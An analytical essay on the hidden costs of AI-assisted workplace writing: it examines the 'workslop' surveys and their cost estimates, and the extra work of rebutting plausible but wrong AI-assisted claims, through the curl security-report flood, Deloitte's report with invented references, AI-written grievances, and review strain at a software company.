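A rough calculation with the screening model of Cowgill and colleagues shows how much this could matter. Let *v* be how uncertain the manager is about a colleague's expertise before reading a memo, measured as a variance. Keep the earlier example's variances of 1 for luck and 2 for an AI boost unrelated to expertise. The manager's average squared error after reading the memo is then

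without AI: *v* / (*v* + 1)

with AI: 3*v* / (*v* + 3)

AI raises the error from 0.50 to 0.75 for a stranger (*v* = 1), as in that example, but only from 0.091 to 0.097 for a colleague whose expertise the manager already knows well (*v* = 0.1). This assumes that the manager knows how much AI usually helps and corrects for it.

But a good record in one subject may be weak evidence of ability in another. The manager may have watched the purchasing officer negotiate contracts for ten years and still have no idea what he knows about databases, so *v* could be almost as high on that subject as for a stranger. The manager might also mistakenly treat the officer's good record in purchasing as evidence about databases, and so trust his memo more than a stranger's. Employers on Freelancer.com could make the same mistake, but they mostly looked at reviews of similar online work.

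The manager also has fewer chances to notice that writing has changed. An employer who receives 60 applications for one job can compare many polished proposals, and finds out fairly soon whether the chosen worker finishes the job. The manager reads one memo about backups, with nothing to compare it to, and may not learn for years that it was wrong. The quick adjustment that Cui and colleagues observed might therefore take much longer in an office.

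In hiring, both the applicant and the employer also know that the applicant is being judged. But the purchasing officer was only trying to cut costs, and the manager may form an opinion of his expertise without deciding to assess it. None of the hiring studies tests this kind of incidental judgement, or whether readers accept a false claim about something other than the writer, such as that a standby server can replace backups.

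Galdin and Silbert expect AI to do less harm when people write to inform rather than to persuade. For example, an employer who uses AI to describe a job more fully could help suitable workers find the job. Much office writing is meant to inform. If the purchasing officer had asked the administrator what the backups were for and used AI to turn her answer into a clear page, the manager could have made a better decision.

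## Surveys of workers who receive poor AI-written work

Companies rarely publish records of how employees judge each other's memos, but researchers can ask the people who receive them. In a widely reported 2025 survey, many workers said that colleagues had sent them poor work that seemed to be AI-generated, and that they thought less of the senders for it. Polished text evidently didn't impress these readers, but the survey couldn't capture cases where readers mistook poor work for good.

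### The workslop survey

BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. The researchers use *workslop* to mean AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that the questionnaire defined the idea without using the word.

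For the main survey question, which Collins (2025) quotes in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, respondents estimated how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the past month fitted a description. The description covers work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looks complete, but is "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Such work may also be overly long, hard to read or fancy, or may sound different than normal.

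About 40% said they had received workslop in that month. The figure was 54% for managers and 38.5% for employees who don't manage anyone, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*. On average, respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If that average includes the 60% who had received none, the other 40% must have given an average estimate of about 39%, which seems very high. If it covers only people who had received some, the average across all respondents is about 6%.

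About half of recipients said the work made them see the sender as less creative (54%), less capable (50%) and less reliable (49%), while 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. Almost a third were less willing to work with that person again.

These ratings don't show that using AI lowered anyone's standing. The recipients had already judged the work poor, and they might have thought just as badly of a colleague who wrote equally poor work without AI. Experiments that vary only whether readers believe AI was involved are much better evidence of a disclosure penalty.

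Senders may never hear about these judgements. MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, quotes a project manager who received poor AI work from a supervisor, felt uncomfortable confronting her, and redid it instead. The supervisor would have seen a good final version and had no reason to doubt her draft.

The survey also asked about sending workslop, and the results depend heavily on the wording, because it is easier to concede that some of your work "may be" poor than to admit that it was. BetterUp reports that 53% of respondents admit that at least some of the work they send may be workslop. But Axios reports that only 18% of those who use AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality.

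### The $9 million estimate

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. The calculation is

annual cost = employees × share affected × monthly cost per affected employee × 12

or

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8,928,000

The small difference is probably due to rounding, since a share of 40.4% would give just over $9 million. BetterUp's article calls the $186 a cost "per employee", but the calculation works only if the figure applies to affected employees. Averaged over the whole company, the cost is about $74 per employee per month.

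The $186 monthly estimate is based on respondents' average salary and the time they remembered losing, which averaged 1 hour and 56 minutes per incident. (BetterUp's article gives 1 hour and 51 minutes, from a sample of 1,004.) At one incident a month, $186 would mean a wage of about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year for a full-time worker. That is implausibly high for an average desk worker, so the researchers may have assumed about two incidents a month. However, Collins describes the question as covering all the time spent on workslop in the past month, in which case there would be no reason to double the reported time.

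The reported share of people affected also depends on respondents' memories and their guesses about what AI wrote. The 10,000 employees are hypothetical, and multiplying by 12 assumes that every month resembles the one respondents remembered.

The calculation also counts all of the recipient's time as a loss to the company, although the sender would have needed time to do the work properly. BetterUp's article reports that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work themselves, which implies that the sender would have needed about an hour and a half. If the sender spent ten minutes generating the workslop, the company lost 30 minutes per incident, not 111, and the annual cost would be about $2.4 million. The recipient still lost the full 111 minutes, while the sender saved about 80.

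Collins's more basic objection is that people also produced plenty of poor work before AI. If the sender would have written a bad memo without AI, the recipient might have spent just as long fixing it, in which case AI added no work. To estimate the damage done by AI, researchers would need to know how much time people spent on colleagues' poor work before AI, or how much they still spend on poor work written without it.

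Collins also points out that the survey didn't ask about good AI work. If each affected employee deals with one incident a month, and the company loses a net 30 minutes each time, a company of 10,000 would lose 2,000 hours a month. It would still save time overall if AI otherwise saved its employees an average of more than 12 minutes a month each.

The closest thing to a reply from the researchers is BetterUp's statement that the $9 million estimate is "a floor, not a ceiling", because it leaves out damaged relationships, staff turnover and lost trust. Those costs may be real, but the estimate still has no baseline for comparison, so it could be too high or too low. BetterUp does acknowledge that AI will increase productivity, depending on how people use it.

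Other reports have made the findings sound stronger. UNLEASH's *40% of AI-generated content is 'workslop'* (2025) reports a share of workers as a share of AI content. Herrera's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) gives the cost as $9 million a year without stating the size of the company.

### Mistakes that recipients don't notice

Respondents had to guess which work was AI-generated, which readers generally struggle to do. The question also suggested signs such as length and difficulty, which may have encouraged wrong guesses. The database administrator's reply about the backups is long and hard to read for a manager with no technical training. The manager could easily count it as workslop, although the administrator wrote it herself and it is correct.

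If the manager found the purchasing officer's memo convincing, the manager would not count it as poor work, and might even say that the officer had recently seemed more capable. But the questionnaire asked about changed opinions only if respondents had received work they considered poor.

The survey therefore can't measure how often people gain a false reputation for expertise. A fall in reported workslop wouldn't be reassuring either. Suppose a worker receives ten flawed AI documents a month and notices the flaws in six. If better models make the flaws harder to see and the worker notices only three, reported workslop halves, even though the worker still receives ten flawed documents and now believes more of them.

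Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. Collins notes that 10% said workslop made their colleagues seem *more* creative, capable, reliable, trustworthy and intelligent, which makes little sense for work they had just described as poor. If this means 10% of recipients, and all of them were careless, they account for about four of the 40 percentage points.

BetterUp's commercial interest is another reason for caution, mainly about its advice. In its infographic, BetterUp recommends more trust within teams and a more confident attitude to AI, then adds, "That's what BetterUp is built for." It also claims that team trust reduces workslop by 61%, but a single survey can show only that people in trusting teams report less workslop. They may receive better work, or they may be slower to suspect a colleague of using AI badly.

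### Time spent correcting AI work

Two surveys published in January 2026, both sponsored by companies that sell business software, also estimated the time people lose to poor AI work. Hanover Research interviewed 3,200 full-time workers at companies with at least $100 million in revenue for Workday's *Beyond Productivity*. All of them used AI or encountered it in their daily work, and half were at director level or above. The automation company Zapier's survey covered 1,100 US AI users at companies with at least 250 employees, and Boulette (2026) reports the results in *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*.

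The surveys measured different things:

| Sponsor | Time that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BetterUp | Dealing with colleagues' poor work that seems AI-generated | Almost 2 hours per incident |
| Workday | Clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output received from others | 37% of the time saved with AI |
| Zapier | Revising or redoing AI output | 4.5 hours a week |

Zapier's figure is almost 20 hours a month. Most of the difference from BetterUp's figure probably comes from the wording, because Zapier's includes the time people spend improving drafts they requested themselves. Boulette calls all of this cleaning up workslop, but some of it is ordinary editing. The purchasing officer changed almost nothing in his memo, so he would report almost no time lost, while a careful colleague who spent two hours checking a similar draft would seem much worse affected.

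Zapier's results on training fit this interpretation. Employees whose employers had trained them to use AI spent an average of five hours a week revising its output, compared with two hours for untrained employees. Yet 94% of the trained group said AI made them more productive, compared with 69% of the untrained group. Boulette suggests that untrained employees barely use AI. That is plausible, but some may also not know what to check.

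Workday's question is closer to BetterUp's, because it asks about output from other people. The 37% is a ratio:

share lost = time spent fixing others' poor AI output / time saved by using AI

Respondents chose from ranges of hours, and Workday used the middle of each range, so an answer of one to three hours would count as two. The ratio's numerator and denominator can come from different people. That makes sense for a whole company, where one employee may save time on a draft that another spends hours correcting. But the ratio doesn't show how much of their saved time individuals lose by correcting their own drafts.

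By Workday's figures, respondents as a group kept 63% of the time AI saved them. That seems to conflict with the report's claim that only 14% of employees consistently get net-positive outcomes from AI. The figures probably differ because Workday sorted people by whether they saved a lot of time and whether they spent a lot fixing poor output. Someone who saved six hours and spent four on fixes would be two hours ahead but might not be counted in the 14%.

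Workday also states that 77% of one group of heavy users check AI work with "more rigor" than human work, but later says that 77% check it with "the same or more rigor". If the second version is correct, the share who check AI work more carefully than human work could be lower than 77%.

The hour or two the administrator spent writing a reply might count in Workday's survey, since she was correcting AI output she received from somebody else. It would count in BetterUp's only if she suspected the memo was AI-written. It probably wouldn't count in Zapier's, because she was disputing the memo rather than revising it. None of the surveys asked specifically about time spent arguing against plausible mistakes.

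Respondents answered both January surveys in November 2025, so the results reflect older models. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of the benefits, based on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults in summer 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

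These savings are also self-reported, and senders may not know about the work they create for others. The purchasing officer could truthfully say that AI saved him a day without knowing that the administrator spent an hour or two on her reply. To calculate what the company gained, researchers would need to ask both of them about the same memo.

### Confidence and pressure to use AI

A survey published in August 2026 has been used as evidence that workers are overconfident about AI. WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies adopt technology, sponsored the survey, and Propeller Insights questioned 2,037 working US adults. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it works on the first try. Half had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by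 hand.

WalkMe's survey didn't compare people's confidence with their performance, as the experiment with questions about films did, so these answers don't establish overconfidence. An experienced user may feel confident because they expect the first attempt to fail and know how to fix it.

Fewer workers admitted to deliberate pretence in the 2026 survey than in 2025. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%, and the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. People may have become more open about using AI, or they may no longer think of unlabelled AI text as something to admit to. Lichtenberg suggests that many no longer need to fake competence because they sincerely believe they have it.

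Among Gen Z, the youngest workers, 45% admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they are, compared with 13% of baby boomers. About 31% of Gen Z workers said this had caused a real problem, such as a mistake or a missed deadline. This survey comes closer than the workslop survey to measuring successful pretence, because people can report their own pretending even if nobody noticed it. But it covers skill with AI rather than knowledge of a subject such as databases. It also misses people like the purchasing officer, who may sincerely have believed his memo.

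Many employees feel they have to use AI whether or not it suits the task. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) that 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals felt pressure to use AI in their roles. CIO Dive reports that more than half of respondents to WalkMe's survey said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same amount of time. Employees could face this second kind of pressure even if nobody cared which tools they used.

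TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* reports that one in six employees in a survey by the recruitment firm Howdy.com said they lie about using AI, and it describes them as pretending to use it. The workers in WalkMe's survey who passed off AI text as their own were instead hiding their use of AI. A manager therefore can't safely assume that employees only overstate or only understate how much they use it.

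Jeffrey Hancock, who led the Stanford side of the workslop survey, told UNLEASH that many companies have "indiscriminate AI mandates" without clear guidance. In the survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. Such pressure could plausibly lead to bad memos, but the published results don't compare the work of employees who felt it with the work of those who didn't.

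AI may also lead people to consult their colleagues less. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which half said they use AI instead of collaborating. But Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that most US workers who use AI frequently said the time they spend collaborating hadn't changed. Both could be true if people skip only a few conversations. The purchasing officer skipped one conversation, in which she could have taken a few minutes to tell the database administrator what the backups were for.

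## Reported cases and costs of answering plausible but wrong AI-assisted arguments

The purchasing officer took a few minutes with a language model to claim that the nightly backups were redundant, and the database administrator needed an hour or two to explain why they weren't. *Rebuttal cost* is the time, effort and standing a person spends showing that a plausible argument is wrong. Records from a software project and a government department give some idea of this cost when AI helped write the argument.

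### Why refuting can take longer than asserting

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a political talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. The remark, now called Brandolini's law, is a saying rather than a measured result.

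It often holds because a writer can make a claim without evidence, while anyone disputing it usually needs some. They may also have to teach the reader something first, as the administrator did.

The imbalance is especially large when a document cites something that doesn't exist. A reader can stop looking for a real article once they find it, but they have to keep searching for an invented one until they are fairly sure it isn't there, and may still wonder whether they missed it.

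Refuting a claim can also be quick. If the memo had given the wrong end date for the backup contract, the administrator could have attached the contract and written one sentence.

Language models have made plausible text much easier to write, but checking it hasn't become as easy. Without a language model, the purchasing officer would probably have given up on the memo or asked the administrator.

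### A worked example

In another invented case, an employee takes ten minutes to generate a memo that makes 12 factual claims. A colleague who doubts it needs ten minutes to check each claim and 30 minutes to write a reply. The colleague spends

rebuttal time = claims checked × minutes per check + minutes to reply

For all 12 claims, that is 12 × 10 + 30 = 150 minutes, or 15 times as long as the employee spent.

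If the conclusion depends on only three of the claims, the colleague can check those and ignore the rest. The total is then 3 × 10 + 30 = 60 minutes, or six times as long. But only someone who can tell which claims matter can do this. The administrator saw at once that the backup memo depended on its claim about the standby server, which she already knew was false, so she spent nearly all her time on the reply. A colleague from the sales department would have had to check much more. The nine unchecked claims also stay in the memo, and someone may copy them into another document.

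A ratio of 15 to 1 doesn't by itself mean that AI has made the colleague's job harder. If the employee had taken 150 minutes to write the same memo by hand, the ratio would have been 1 to 1, but the colleague would still have spent 150 minutes on it. The colleague is worse off if AI leads to more such memos or to more mistakes in each. If the employee now sends three memos a month instead of one, the colleague spends 450 minutes a month on them instead of 150, while the employee spends 30 instead of 150.

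The time each person spends also depends on who has to find the evidence. Suppose the company asks the employee to quote a source for each of the three important claims. This takes him ten minutes per claim, and the colleague then needs only two minutes to check each one. If one claim is wrong, the colleague spends 36 minutes, including the reply, and the employee spends 40. The employee might also notice the mistake himself, and then nobody has to write a reply.

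### What an objector can lose

Objecting can also hurt a person's standing. Once the manager has the memo, he or she may ask the administrator to prove that the company needs the backups, instead of asking the purchasing officer to prove that it doesn't. The administrator then has to defend an arrangement that nobody had questioned before, and may seem to be blocking a saving.

If she wins the argument, the company keeps its backups and its order records, and the manager never sees the loss she prevented, whereas the officer's saving would have appeared in the next budget.

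Objecting is probably riskier when the sender is more senior, as in the case of the project manager who redid a supervisor's poor AI draft without telling her. It may also be riskier for people who have to object often, because an employee who corrects a memo every week may seem difficult even if every correction is right.

The person who objects bears these burdens, while the company gets most of the benefit. An employee who cares mainly about their own position may therefore stay silent even when an objection would be worth far more to the company than the hour it takes.

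It is still unknown how much standing people lose by disputing an AI-assisted argument, because the experiments on AI advice and on writers who use AI didn't include a colleague who objects. Researchers could measure this by giving managers the same memo and the same correct objection, varying whether the managers know that AI wrote the memo, and asking them to rate the objector.

### False security reports to curl

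Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In 2019, the project began paying people who reported genuine security flaws in it. By July 2025, it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025). Only about 5% of the reports submitted that year had turned out to be genuine, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop.

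These reports could look serious. One was titled "Stack-based Buffer Overflow in TELNET NEW_ENV Option Handling", which sounds like an expert's work, as "recovery point objective" does in the backup memo. The security team couldn't safely dismiss such a report without checking it, because a real flaw could affect a huge number of devices.

Stenberg estimated that three or four of the team's seven members worked on each report, perhaps for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. He had seen eight reports in the previous week, which implies 12 to 96 hours, although the higher figure assumes that every report was among the slowest. He works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and one bad report could use up all of that time.

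If 5% of the reports were genuine and 20% were AI slop, about 75% were neither. Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of these too, but he couldn't tell, and they took just as much work. He also thought that many of the people who sent AI slop believed they were helping. Like the purchasing officer, they may have trusted a confident answer about a subject they didn't know.

In 2026, the reports became much better, but the team's workload grew. By April, AI slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) gives the volume of reports a month later.

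| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | about 2 a week | more than 1 a day |
| Confirmed as security flaws | about 5% | 15–16% |
| Not confirmed, per week | about 2 | about 6 |

The last row follows from the other two. Although the reports were about three times as likely to be right, the team had to rule out about three times as many supposed security flaws. Many of these reports still identified an ordinary bug. They were also long and detailed, which probably made them slower to check.

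In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours for the first time. Much of that time went to writing fixes and public warnings for real flaws, rather than rebutting wrong reports. Halfway through preparing one release, the team had already confirmed twelve flaws, a record for the project. Accurate AI-assisted claims can therefore also overload the people who check them, though in this case the work made curl safer for its users.

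### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that helps enforce the conditions for welfare payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that didn't exist.

Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes before publication. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, according to a second set of documents from the department. The list included broken links and a missing page number but did not mention any of the invented works. Checking the format of a reference is much quicker than checking whether the work exists and supports the claim.

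A welfare academic found the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. Fortune (2025) identifies Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, as the person who alerted the media. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote two of the books that the report attributed to her. Without her confirmation, other readers could have checked only by searching for the books until they gave up.

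Deloitte's first proposed statement to the press began, "We stand by our work and the findings in the report." It described the problem as a few titles that didn't fully match their sources. In a letter that evening, Deloitte apologised and admitted errors, but said they were limited to the footnotes and the reference list.

Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report quoted a judge, citing two numbered paragraphs of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Deloitte later revised its summary of the case in the body of the report, so the errors had not been limited to the references, and anyone who had accepted the letter's assurance would have stopped checking too early.

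The letter also shows how a correction can create more work for a checker. The report had cited one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford in six footnotes, each with its own page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real book chapter, which Crawford had co-written, but gave no page numbers, so a reader checking whether it supported the six claims would have had to look through the whole chapter.

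The journalist had also objected that the report used an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney to support a recommendation, although the article argued against a related practice. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic" and "misguided", and explained why it thought the recommendation was compatible with Carney's argument. Showing that a report has misused a real article requires an argument about what the article means, which is harder than showing that a book doesn't exist, since one email from the supposed author can do that.

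Somebody, apparently at the department, then checked the footnotes one by one, up to number 141 in the main report. Many entries read "unable to find" or "unable to locate". The same article was marked as accurate in one place and as needing review in another. The documents don't record how long the check took. At ten minutes per footnote, as in the worked example, it would have taken about 23 hours.

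Deloitte told Australia's finance department that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte hadn't told it this, and demanded that the firm return the final contract payment of A$97,587. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

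That refund compensated the department for a poor report and did not pay the people who had exposed it. Its size depended on how Deloitte and the department had divided the payments, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of rebuttal. The case doesn't show that the report's conclusions were wrong. Deloitte maintained that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged, but readers had lost part of the evidence they could have used to judge them.

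### AI-written grievances

In Britain, employees increasingly use AI to write *grievances*, which are formal complaints to an employer. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports that 60% of 200 human resources professionals suspected AI involvement in at least one grievance. The law firm also says that 60% of businesses have handled AI-generated grievances, but the respondents only suspected AI use, and a large company that suspected it in one grievance out of hundreds would still count toward the 60%.

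More recent surveys suggest that such complaints are spreading. According to *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026), nearly three-quarters of European business leaders report an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that one in three UK employers with a growing number of disputes considers AI-written complaints a significant cause.

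Some of these documents are very long. An article on the website of the legal directory Chambers mentions a grievance that reportedly ran to 1,000 pages and included a user guide. Reading it once at two minutes a page would take about 33 hours.

Ailie Murray, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, writes that AI-assisted grievances look polished but often contain irrelevant arguments and inaccuracies. Employers mustn't prejudge any of the claims, so they still have to review them all carefully and respond. They can't save time by checking only three claims out of 12, but they can write a shorter reply. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, advises against answering such grievances point by point. If a shorter reply takes ten minutes instead of 30, the total in the worked example falls only from 150 minutes to 130.

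The employer pays for this work, which usually falls to its human resources staff and lawyers. In the backup case, the burden fell on one employee with little power. In a grievance, the person who uses AI is often the weaker party. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* points out that AI may help people who can't afford a lawyer, or whose first language isn't English, to express concerns they would otherwise struggle to raise. Some AI-written grievances will be right, and spending time on those is part of treating staff fairly.

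Most of this evidence comes from law firms that advise employers and so have some reason to emphasise the problem. Their polls and impressions also can't show how many AI-written grievances were wrong, or how many the same employees would have written without AI.

### Why cases don't show how often this happens

Published cases mostly leave out mistakes that someone caught in time or that nobody noticed. The Deloitte case became public because an academic recognised the invented books. The number of known cases can also grow simply because more journalists look for them.

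Stenberg's figures are better in this respect because they cover all the reports that curl received. But those reports came from strangers, who lost almost nothing if they were wrong and, until February 2026, could earn money if they were right. Colleagues are in a very different position because they have to keep working together.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-assisted work across a whole software company, whether or not anything went wrong. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before the company accepts it. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

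The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the weeks after an AI-authored change. AI may not have caused all of the doubling, since the researchers' main estimate of its effect is an increase of about 46%.

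This is good evidence that a company can get much more work from AI without an obvious rise in its error rate. However, more work at the same error rate still means more errors. Reversals per developer did go up, though more slowly than pull requests.

The cost appeared in reviewing. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. He and colleagues report these changes in how the company handled them:

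| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The company kept up by letting AI do more of the checking and letting people approve more changes without comment.

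Less careful review could let through mistakes that only appear much later. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals and quick fixes does not capture some defects, or code that works but will be hard to maintain. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable setting because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical review rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few people with many AI-assisted changes may account for it.

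Code is also easier to check than most office writing. Developers can run automated tests on a change and can often reverse it if it causes trouble. If the purchasing officer's company cancels its backups and then loses a table, reversing the decision won't restore the table.

### Rules that organisations have tried

Before curl stopped paying for reports, it tried several ways to keep out AI slop. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that curl made people declare on a form whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

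Deloitte also had an internal policy on telling clients about AI use, and acknowledged to the department that its staff hadn't followed it. These rules were weak, probably because declarations depend on people to report something that may count against them. A declaration also leaves the checking to the reader, so even if Deloitte had disclosed the AI use, someone would still have had to look up the references.

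Stenberg considered charging a fee that reporters would get back if they were right, which would have made a report a costly signal. Let *B* be the payment for a genuine flaw, *F* the fee and *p* the chance that a report is right. Someone who only wants money should then send a report if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

or if *p* is above *F* / (*B* + *F*). Curl's past payments averaged about $1,100 per flaw. With a $100 fee, it would make sense to send a report only if it had at least an 8% chance of being right. A person with a 5% chance would lose $40 on average, while an expert with an even chance would gain $500. Without a fee, almost any chance was worth a few minutes with a language model.

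The fee wouldn't have deterred people who wrongly believed what the model told them. Stenberg also thought a fee would be hostile for an open project, and curl had no system for collecting it. In an office, a manager can achieve something similar without charging a fee by asking the sender for evidence, which is easy to provide for someone who already has it.

Curl instead ended the payments on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, to another site. In his email *Daniel's week* (February 2026), Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving, but some were still AI slop and it was too early to judge. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) says it returned because leaving had been a mistake.

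The improvement in quality began that month, but ending the payments may not have caused it. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules at the same time, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. However, the poll was informal, and ending the payments might also have prevented some bad reports to curl.

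For companies like the one they studied, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, alongside any output target. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. The study didn't test either idea, but both would at least make a company notice when its reviewers can't keep up.

In October 2026, curl began handling reports of minor flaws in public so that more people could share the work. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work each report takes.
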